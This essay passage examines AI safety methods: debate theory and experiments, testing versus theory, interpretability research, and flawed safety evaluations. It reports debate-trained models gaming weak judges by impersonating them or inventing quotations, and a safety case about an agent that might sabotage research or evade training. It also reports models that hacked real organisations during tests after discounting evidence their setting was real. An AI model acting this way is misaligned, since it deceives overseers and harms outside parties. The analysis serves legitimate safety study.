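In words, there is an opening statement $x_0$ such that, for every reply $x_1$, there is an answer $x_2$, and so on, with the judge accepting at the end. Earlier work had shown that any PSPACE question can be written in this form with polynomially many turns. So a polynomial-time judge can settle any question in PSPACE by watching a single debate, if both sides play optimally.

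Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers. Suppose two people, Alice and Bob, play a small version. Alice says there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are really six. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and her two numbers must add up to seven. At least one of them must then be wrong, and Bob picks it:

| Range in dispute | True count | Alice's claims about the halves | Bob picks |
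|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 6 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9 to 16 | 2 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13 to 16 | 1 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15 to 16 | 0 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge does a few additions, sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and declares Bob the winner. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a dispute about the first trillion numbers would take about 40 rounds. Bob has to count the primes to know which half to pick, but the judge never does.

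### What the theorem idealises

Irving and colleagues called these complexity arguments "analogies only" and said that debate would need extensive testing before anyone could trust it. The theorem assumes that debaters play optimally, however much computing that takes, but training real systems may not produce optimal play. For example, both debaters might learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies, and then lose to a version that starts lying again. The debaters' objective also matters. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) gives an example in which debate leads to many mistakes if the debaters minimise their worst-case losses, but few if they minimise regret.

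The theorem also assumes that the judge is always right about the small step at the end. People tend to accept bad arguments for conclusions they already believe, and a debater could exploit this. The question also has to break down into steps that the judge can check. Counting the primes in a range breaks down this way because the counts for the two halves add up to the total, but a doctor's hunch based on thousands of patients may not.

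The paper's one experiment stayed close to these ideal conditions. The judge was a small neural network that identified handwritten digits from a few pixels. It was right 59.4 per cent of the time when it saw six random pixels, and 88.9 per cent of the time when two debaters argued for different digits and took turns revealing pixels. But the debaters could not lie about a pixel, and they chose their moves by simulating thousands of games against that same judge.

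### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people, mostly about physics. They found ways to stop several kinds of cheating, such as exploiting ambiguous words. But they found no way to stop a dishonest debater from making a long argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, although neither could find the mistake.

Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows a practical way to find its factors. Suppose Alice claims that it has no factors, and argues that there are none below some number X and none above it. Bob knows that one of these statements is false, but he would have to start factoring the number to say which. If he guesses, Alice can split the range he picks in two and leave him with the same problem. If her argument has a million small steps and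 one of them is false, checking a single step at random will find the error in an average of one debate in a million.

The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because honest debaters need them too, and a dishonest opponent can always say that a long argument must contain a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano thought a judge might learn to recognise the trick with RSA-2048, but they could construct subtler versions for every physics question they were studying. In these versions, the debater keeps adding relevant claims that each have about an even chance of being true if the debater's answer is wrong. If the claims are independent, ten of them are all true only about one time in a thousand. The debater therefore almost certainly has a false claim to build on, without knowing which one it is.

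This left the theorem intact but showed that its assumption of unlimited computing power matters. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of work, people can trust only conclusions in a complexity class called MA. This class is like NP, except that the checker may use random numbers and occasionally make a mistake. By this measure, debate can settle little more than a judge could by checking a complete written argument.

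### Changing the rules

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) accepted roughly this limit and tried to save the judge's time instead. They treated human judgement as an oracle, a black box that a computation can consult in a single step. The best-known theorems about checking the work of one powerful system fail once a computation can consult a black box, so their method has two systems compete. (*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) has since developed methods of this kind that use only one system.) An honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. People have to judge only a fixed number of steps, so checking a thousand-page contract would take no more human judgements than checking a ten-page one.

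The drawback is that a debater must write out the whole argument in a form people could follow. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that such an argument can be too long to write out even when the AI system's reasoning was short. If the debaters expand only the part in dispute, obfuscation becomes possible again.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) removes the requirement that the opponent find the mistake. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach a claim that a person can judge. Alice gains the size of Bob's error if she is right about its direction and loses the same amount if she is wrong.

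Suppose Alice's argument depends on ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob can give each subclaim a 90 per cent chance of being true and still be certain that the argument fails. If Alice picks one and says his estimate is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so on average she gains nothing.

An honest Alice now has a harder task, because Bob can cast a little doubt on everything. The theorem therefore promises that she can win only if her argument is stable. Let $\varepsilon$ be the highest probability that any one subclaim has the wrong answer. An argument is $\rho$-stable if

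$$P(\text{the conclusion changes})\le\rho\,\varepsilon$$

Suppose 60 of 90 studies find that a drug works. If 15 of the 60, chosen at random, are wrong, each has a 1/4 chance of being wrong and the majority is certain to disappear, so $\rho$ is 4. In a mathematical proof with 100 steps, one wrong step is enough to invalidate the proof. If every step is equally likely to be the wrong one, each has a 1/100 chance of being wrong, so $\rho$ is 100. The theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average reward of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, where $d$ is the number of levels of subclaims. With three levels, this guaranteed minimum is 1/256 for the drug studies but only one in a hundred million for the proof.

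Stability affects how useful the method is more than how safe it is. If Alice has only an unstable argument, she will tend to lose even when she is right, but Bob can still defeat false arguments. To do so, he may need much more computing power than Alice. The bound on his computation includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims at each level. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. Complexity theorists can treat it as a constant as long as $q$ is fixed, but it matters for the cost of running a real system. The bound is an upper limit, so a trained system might need far less computation.

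An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem false. Three of the paper's authors found and corrected the error. It would have mattered little to researchers who took only the idea of asking for probabilities from the theorem, but a safety argument that relied on the theorem would have been flawed.

### Experiments with real judges

Most experiments have used much simpler debates than these. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about a text that the judge couldn't see. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive improved the results. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried debate on mathematics, coding and logic, without hiding information from the judge. Debate had a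 smaller advantage over "consultancy", in which a single system argues for an answer, and it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Some of the earlier benefit may therefore have come from debaters supplying missing evidence rather than from better checking of arguments.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested newer models with all the information in view. One model proposed an answer and defended it, with or without a critic, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The last column shows how many points the critic added to a score that averages how well the judge recognised right and wrong answers:

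| Task | Debaters | Judge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |

The last two changes could easily be due to chance. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the theory, extra turns let a judge settle harder questions, so these experiments used very little of the power the theorem describes.

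Rebuttals may matter more in training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. By 60 per cent of the way through training, nearly all its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic, and its accuracy was falling while its reward rose. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without one, and then held up. A solver trained on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent.

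The critic learned to fool the judge too. In early trials it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, so the researchers limited its objections to 150 words. Even when they told it to confirm correct solutions, it learned to attack them, because it earned reward by winning. When they weakened the judge, the critic won with invented quotations. Letting the solver reply restored accuracy nearly to its level with the normal judge, which is some evidence that longer debates help. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach the players to fool the judge unless researchers restrict them.

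*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports 507 human judgements about unfamiliar technologies, with copies of Claude Opus 4.5 as the debaters. About half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while hearing one adviser left it at about 50. The improvement from debate is real, but random guessing between the two answers would score 50. AI judges had mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85 to 79, though the fall may have been chance.

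A dishonest debater may also have more ways to win than the theory assumes. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. In some debates, one side used padding, jargon, fallacies or a misleading first impression. These tricks moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. The researchers had picked tricks that already worked on at least one AI judge, and only one side used them in any debate. If both sides used them equally well, the effects might cancel, but both arguments would then be misleading.

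*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) provides weak evidence on the other side. It reports that models argue more persuasively for positions they already believe, but it used questions of opinion, and a model's beliefs can be false.

### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. They describe it as the first such sketch whose central evidence is theory about training instead of test results. It has four main claims:

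| Claim | What theory would supply | What it leaves to evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the agent to debate well | A proof that good play is possible with realistic computing power | Signs that training has settled, and that the agent isn't avoiding strategies so that training can't reinforce them |
| An agent that debates well is mostly correct | A proof that debate nearly matches an exhaustive debate of every argument and counterargument | Trials of human judges, and tests of the AI models that stand in for them |
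| Its error rate stays low in use | A bound on losses if training continues and no single decision matters much | Checks that developers have set up the continued training properly |
| The remaining errors can't add up to a disaster | Little | Facts about the setting, such as an isolated data centre that operators regularly reset |

The sketch also lacks some of the evidence it needs. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an agent isn't avoiding strategies it should try, and Buhl and colleagues were not sure how to show that real research questions are stable. They say that no one could make a strong safety argument from the sketch yet. They expect random mistakes by judges to average out, but worry about systematic ones. Judges who reliably vote for padded arguments are making a systematic mistake, so the results from Liu and from Kenton bear directly on the second claim. *Clear, Compelling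 Arguments* (2026) objects that safety cases of this kind depart from practice in established safety-critical industries, where engineers use safety cases to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life.

Complexity theory is a premise of this safety case. Without a correct proof that debate approximates the exhaustive version, the second claim loses its main support, however well the agent does in trials. Buhl and colleagues relied on prover-estimator debate before it was published, and the first published proof contained the error about stability.

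Researchers used complexity theory as a guide in the experiments, taking from it the idea of setting two systems against each other and giving the judge only a small part of the work. But Kenton and colleagues measured accuracy against known correct answers, so their results would hold even if every theorem about debate were false. As with deep Q-learning, the theorems cover a different procedure from the one the researchers ran. Complexity theory also guided the repairs to debate by explaining why obfuscated arguments work and what new rules would have to achieve. However, Barnes and Christiano showed how serious the problem of obfuscated arguments was by watching people argue about physics.

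Debate is meant for questions without an answer key. Researchers couldn't measure how often the winner was right on these questions, so they would have to rely more on theory for a reason to think that winning is evidence of being right. The proofs offer such a reason, but only when the question breaks down into steps a person can judge and the judge is reliable on the final steps.

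## Whether testing can take the place of theory

People have often made things work long before they could explain why they worked. If researchers can test a safety method thoroughly, the theory behind it may not need to be true.

### Engines, heat and crops

Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, more than a century before physicists had a correct theory of heat and work. James Watt and others made engines several times more efficient, mostly by trying changes and measuring how much coal they saved. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* compares this to AI today, when developers know that language models work but not how.

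An inefficient steam engine only wastes coal, which its owner can see in his bills, but a bursting boiler kills people. Boiler explosions killed thousands in the nineteenth century, including more than a thousand on the Mississippi steamboat *Sultana* in 1865. Rudolf Clausius had published the basic laws of thermodynamics by then, so having the right theory of engines did not make boilers safe. Engineers made them safe over several decades with better metal, safety valves and inspections.

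One way to test a boiler was to fill it with cold water and raise the pressure well above its working level. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler would split and leak instead of exploding. Inspectors could do this without a theory of heat engines, but they had to know that pressure bursts boilers whether it comes from water or steam. The test could miss faults that appear only in hot metal. A similar test for an AI system would put it under more temptation than it will meet in use, in a setting where it can do no harm. But researchers know much less about what makes an AI system fail than inspectors knew about boilers.

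Sadi Carnot's work on ideal engines shows that a false theory can lead to a true result. Carnot thought that heat was caloric, a fluid that cannot be created or destroyed, and that it drives an engine by flowing from hot to cold, as falling water drives a mill wheel. In fact, an engine turns some of the heat into work. Yet Carnot correctly concluded that no engine working between two given temperatures can be more efficient than a reversible one, which is one that can also run backwards, using work to move heat from cold to hot.

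Suppose a reversible engine gets 40 units of work from 100 units of heat, and an inventor claims to get 50. He could use 40 of his 50 units to run the reversible engine backwards, which would return all 100 units of heat to the hot side. On the caloric theory, everything would then be as it was at the start, except for 10 extra units of work that came from nothing. On the modern theory, the inventor's engine passes 50 units of heat to the cold side and the reversed engine takes 60 out, so the extra work comes from cooling the cold side further. Physicists consider both results impossible, so the inventor must be wrong on either theory.

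Carnot's conclusion survived because it didn't depend on what heat is. But nobody could be sure of that in 1824, and the caloric theory also implied, wrongly, that an engine gives off as much heat as it takes in. Clausius found out which results were sound by redoing the argument with a better theory. Researchers who derive a safety result from an idealised theory of agency can likewise try redoing the argument with a rival theory, if they have one.

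Farmers in Mexico began turning a wild grass into maize about nine thousand years ago, and people had bred nearly all of today's crops before biologists rediscovered Gregor Mendel's work on heredity in 1900. Farmers saved seed from the plants they liked best. Training a neural network is more like breeding crops than building an engine, since developers also keep whatever scores well without knowing how it works.

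Breeders could select only for qualities they could see in the conditions they had. In the 1840s many poor families in Ireland lived on one high-yielding potato, the Lumper. They grew it from pieces of the previous crop, so the plants were nearly identical. Good harvests could not reveal that almost all of them were vulnerable to a blight that had not yet reached Ireland. The blight arrived in 1845, and about a million people died in the famine that followed.

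Genetics did not end such mistakes. By 1970 most American maize shared a trait that breeders had introduced to save labour, and a fungus that attacked plants with this trait destroyed about 15 per cent of the crop. Copies of an AI model are even more alike than Lumpers were, so a weakness that testers miss in one copy will be in all of them.

### A disease that has not appeared yet

In 2021 the alignment researcher Adam Shimi compared alignment to curing a disease that doesn't exist yet, when a doctor couldn't collect data or try drugs on patients. Scientists test their claims against observations, and engineers try their best design, see how it fails and improve it. Shimi argued that alignment researchers can't simply borrow these checks, because the systems they worry about did not exist and might be so dangerous that people would get only one chance to get them right. Researchers can experiment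 on toy problems and existing systems, but they then have to argue that the results carry over.

Shimi still wanted researchers to learn from science, engineering, and every other way of gaining knowledge. He particularly admired theoretical computer scientists. One of his examples is the simplex algorithm, which solves planning problems quickly in practice even though its running time can grow exponentially in the worst case. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained that this happens because the worst cases are so rare that adding a little random noise to one almost always makes it easy.

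Shimi sees a similar pattern in the power-seeking theorems. Goals that give an agent no reason to seek power are rare, so designers who aim for one and miss slightly will probably get a goal that gives the agent a reason. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because Spielman and Teng studied small errors, while the theorems shuffle an agent's rewards completely. A designer's mistake might be much smaller than that.

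Much of Shimi's premise is now out of date, because researchers can run experiments on highly capable systems and investigate what goes wrong, as Shimi's doctor could once the first patients arrived. In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The blogger Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

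Checking the system is still harder than checking its proof. A computer can verify 76,000 lines of Lean without any information about Claude, but no similar check can verify that Claude will behave well next year. Developers also keep building more capable models, and a test of today's model is evidence about the next one only if the two are alike in the ways that matter. Shimi's problem therefore returns with each new model, but it is milder because the step from one model to the next is much smaller than the one people had to imagine in 2021.

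### Loads nobody has tried

A long record of good behaviour can be misleading. In Herbert Simon's example, a bridge is just a level surface to drivers until somebody overloads it. In May 1847 Robert Stephenson's cast-iron railway bridge over the River Dee at Chester collapsed under a train, killing five people. Trains had crossed it safely for months, but earlier that day workers had spread a heavy layer of stone on the deck.

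Counting successful trials, such as safe crossings of a bridge, gives only limited evidence that a system is safe. If a system fails with probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures falls to 5 per cent when $n$ is about $3/p$. Testers therefore need about 3,000 trials without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in a thousand trials, and about three million to be as confident that it fails less than once in a million. AI developers can run far more trials than bridge builders can, but the calculation assumes that the trials are a fair sample of what the system will face. A bridge tested only with carts may still fail under a locomotive, however many carts have crossed it.

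Bridge engineers break samples of metal in a laboratory and use a theory of stress to work out what the whole bridge can bear. They then allow for errors by making the bridge several times stronger than the calculation requires. The theory can be somewhat idealised, for instance by treating every beam as uniform, but without it engineers could not calculate the bridge's strength from tests on the samples.

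*Towards a Philosophy of Science of the Artificial* points out that two designs can behave alike in a wide range of conditions and differ in conditions that neither was made for. An AI system might meet such conditions when it gets a new ability, or real power over something it previously handled only in exercises. Researchers have no equation that relates a system's response to a small temptation to its response to a large one, and they don't know how big a safety margin they need.

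### Whether a theory would arrive in time

In his 2017 assessment, Daniel Dewey understood the case for agent foundations research as an argument about problems nobody has thought of. At some point people may be unable to correct an advanced AI system. If its designers don't really know what they are doing, they will make many mistakes, and even a small one could be catastrophic. Tests can't be relied on to find such mistakes, because people tend to test for problems they have thought of.

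Dewey agreed with much of this but thought the theory had only about a 25 per cent chance of applying to the first advanced AI systems. If those systems came soon, they would probably resemble the machine learning of the time, which researchers found extremely difficult to relate to a complete set of axioms. Applying the theory might also take too much computation, and an approximation that needed less might lose the properties that made the theory attractive.

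Dewey gave the research about a 20 per cent chance of significantly helping people build aligned systems if it matured and researchers did little other alignment work. He lowered this to about 10 per cent after allowing for other work. His preferred alternative was to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration, but he considered this a much weaker case than the one he thought MIRI was making.

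Dewey has been right about timing so far, but people may still need a theory before they can be confident in the systems they have built. Abram Demski argued this in reply to similar doubts from Rohin Shah. He thought it quite possible that people would build capable AI "blindly", with a lot of computing power and enough tricks, but he thought they would need a better understanding to align it with high confidence. He shared Shah's pessimism about getting the theory in time, but he was much more pessimistic about managing without it, so he worked as if it could arrive.

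Demski's reasoning makes sense for a researcher choosing what to study, since the work will matter most if the theory arrives, but it is less useful to a company deciding whether to release a model next month. Dewey and Demski could both be right, in which case developers will have powerful systems before anyone can be confident in them. Rice and Manheim point out that relying on a less precise theory adds assumptions, including that the theory leaves out nothing critical. Developers who can't wait for a precise theory can at least try to test those assumptions, as interpretability researchers have recently done with one of their own.

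### Sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers examine what happens inside a neural network. They began by studying single neurons, but many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. A famous one in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied a possible explanation. Superposition is the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a combination of neurons. Two neurons, for example, can store three concepts:

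| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Tree | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A concept's score is found by multiplying each neuron's activation by the matching number in the concept's row and adding the results. If the picture shows only a cat, the activations are 1 and 0. "Cat" then scores 1 and the other concepts score −0.5, which the network can treat as absent. If the picture shows a cat and a car, the activations are the sum of their rows, 0.5 and 0.87, and both concepts score only 0.5. So the arrangement works well as long as the concepts rarely appear together.

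If real networks do this, single neurons are the wrong thing to study. Researchers therefore trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to find the combinations. It rewrites a set of activations $x$ as a sum of directions $d_i$ from a large dictionary, each with a strength $f_i$ of zero or more. Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

$$\Big\lVert x-\sum_i f_i d_i\Big\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

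The squared term penalises inaccurate copies of the activations. The other term penalises using many directions at once, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of that penalty. Researchers hoped that each direction, or "feature", would match a concept they could name.

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how these hopes faded. In a very simple network with 512 neurons, researchers found a feature that seemed to represent God. On closer inspection, such a feature might respond to anything vaguely religious or awe-inspiring, or even to text with no logical connection. Different teams mapping the same model got different maps. Sparse autoencoders can also do well on common overall measures even on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. By 2025, the features had generally done no better than simpler methods in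 practical work such as lie detection.

These results showed that the tool was disappointing, but they did not settle whether the theory was false or the tool applied it poorly. Google DeepMind's interpretability team decided not to wait for an answer. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Smith wrote with Neel Nanda and six other colleagues in December 2025, describes a move away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now picks problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI and measures its progress by experiment.

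Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. It used to aim mainly at a full understanding of how networks work, but now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within about 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). A team that works this way can use a doubtful theory of how networks store concepts as a guide, because it will drop any tool that fails at the task.

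### A second look at neurons

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped make the cat-and-car neuron famous, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others had misread it. He blames most of the apparent jumble on poor tools and on networks that had learned badly. He now thinks the neuron detects V shapes. It also responds to foxes' faces and the corners of pool tables, but not to a snail's shell.

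Cammarata also tested the theory more directly. If networks mix unrelated concepts when they run out of neurons, smaller networks should mix more of them. He trained versions of InceptionV1, updated with later improvements to its architecture, across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks had broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, but did not mix unrelated concepts. In the last layer, where he had once found almost no interpretable neurons, 99 to 100 per cent were now easy to interpret.

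Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, where a neuron's positive and negative activations count as separate poles. In 2023 his project at OpenAI had interpreted only 1.7 per cent of neurons, but in an older model, GPT-2 XL. Zvi notes in *I Can See Everything* that the two figures aren't directly comparable. For a closer comparison, the Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL. Most of the improvement must therefore come from better tools or looser standards, not from newer networks.

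According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Nanda suspects the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and he thinks it doesn't significantly change the outlook for interpretability. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage depends on choices such as how to count weak activations.

Other researchers have found support for studying neurons directly. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already reported that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, found that short descriptions can capture what neurons do and that researchers can predict when neurons fire.

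Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. They found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" in response both to questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to questions about the Gospel of John. Its responses would seem arbitrary if one looked only at what makes it fire.

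Superposition may still be real, since toy networks can learn it. But it seems to have been a poor guide to large networks, because it persuaded many researchers that single neurons weren't worth studying. Tests showed that the dictionaries weren't very useful, but didn't show that neurons were better to study. Cammarata had seen the cat-and-car images hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds wondering what they had in common.

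The new findings don't give safety researchers a complete picture of a model either. In Nanda's example, a neuron that detects pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one that represents socks. To rule that out, researchers would need to understand combinations of neurons too, and be able to tell that they hadn't missed any.

### What a test takes for granted

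Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that a safety test was misleading people. Developers use "unlearning" methods to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, and often check the result with a standard set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. Shone and Dunlap examined 23 public models that had gone through unlearning, according to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026). The models' scores had dropped towards random guessing, while their general abilities had held up.

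Shone and Dunlap then compared the probabilities that each model gave to the text of the possible answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer was still the most probable on most of the questions that the original model had got right. In the models that did best on the standard test, some neurons fired 20 to 100 times more strongly on cybersecurity text after unlearning. These neurons added noise that spoiled the answer but left the knowledge in place. Restoring a small group of altered neurons brought the lost answers back in some models, while restoring random neurons had almost no effect.

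The standard test rests on the assumption that a model that can't pick the right option doesn't know the answer. Shone and Dunlap didn't test whether the 14 models could help anyone carry out an attack, so the number may overstate the danger. But a developer who relied on the usual score would have had no reason to check whether the models could help.

Tests of hacking ability went more seriously wrong in 2026. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several incidents. Anthropic staff reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and discovered that Claude had hacked three organisations, which the company announced on 30 July. A model from Meta hacked another company after a mistake in setting up a test gave it internet access. In September Google reported that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test in May, in one case by guessing passwords.

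*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) reports Anthropic's investigation of its own cases, of which there were four by then. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

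The testers were assuming that nothing the models did could affect anyone outside. In a properly sealed test there would be no real victims, so a model that would ignore signs of them would look much like one that is simply doing the exercise. A model may also behave better in a test because it suspects that people are watching. To draw conclusions about real use, testers need to know what situation a model thinks it is in, which is becoming harder to tell from what it writes. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

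The total number of runs can also make hacking seem rarer than it was when Claude had the opportunity. If the three organisations correspond to three runs, Claude hacked a real organisation about once in 47,000 runs, but most of those runs may have given it no way to reach one. If only 30 did, the rate among those 30 was one in ten. A safety argument would need the rate among runs where Claude could reach a real organisation, and testers can't calculate that without knowing which runs those were.

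In October 2026 Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This makes the tests safer but less like the work that many AI systems do. Boiler inspectors made a similar compromise when they tested with cold water instead of steam, but they had a fair idea of what difference it made, whereas AI testers know much less about how disconnecting a model from the internet changes its behaviour.
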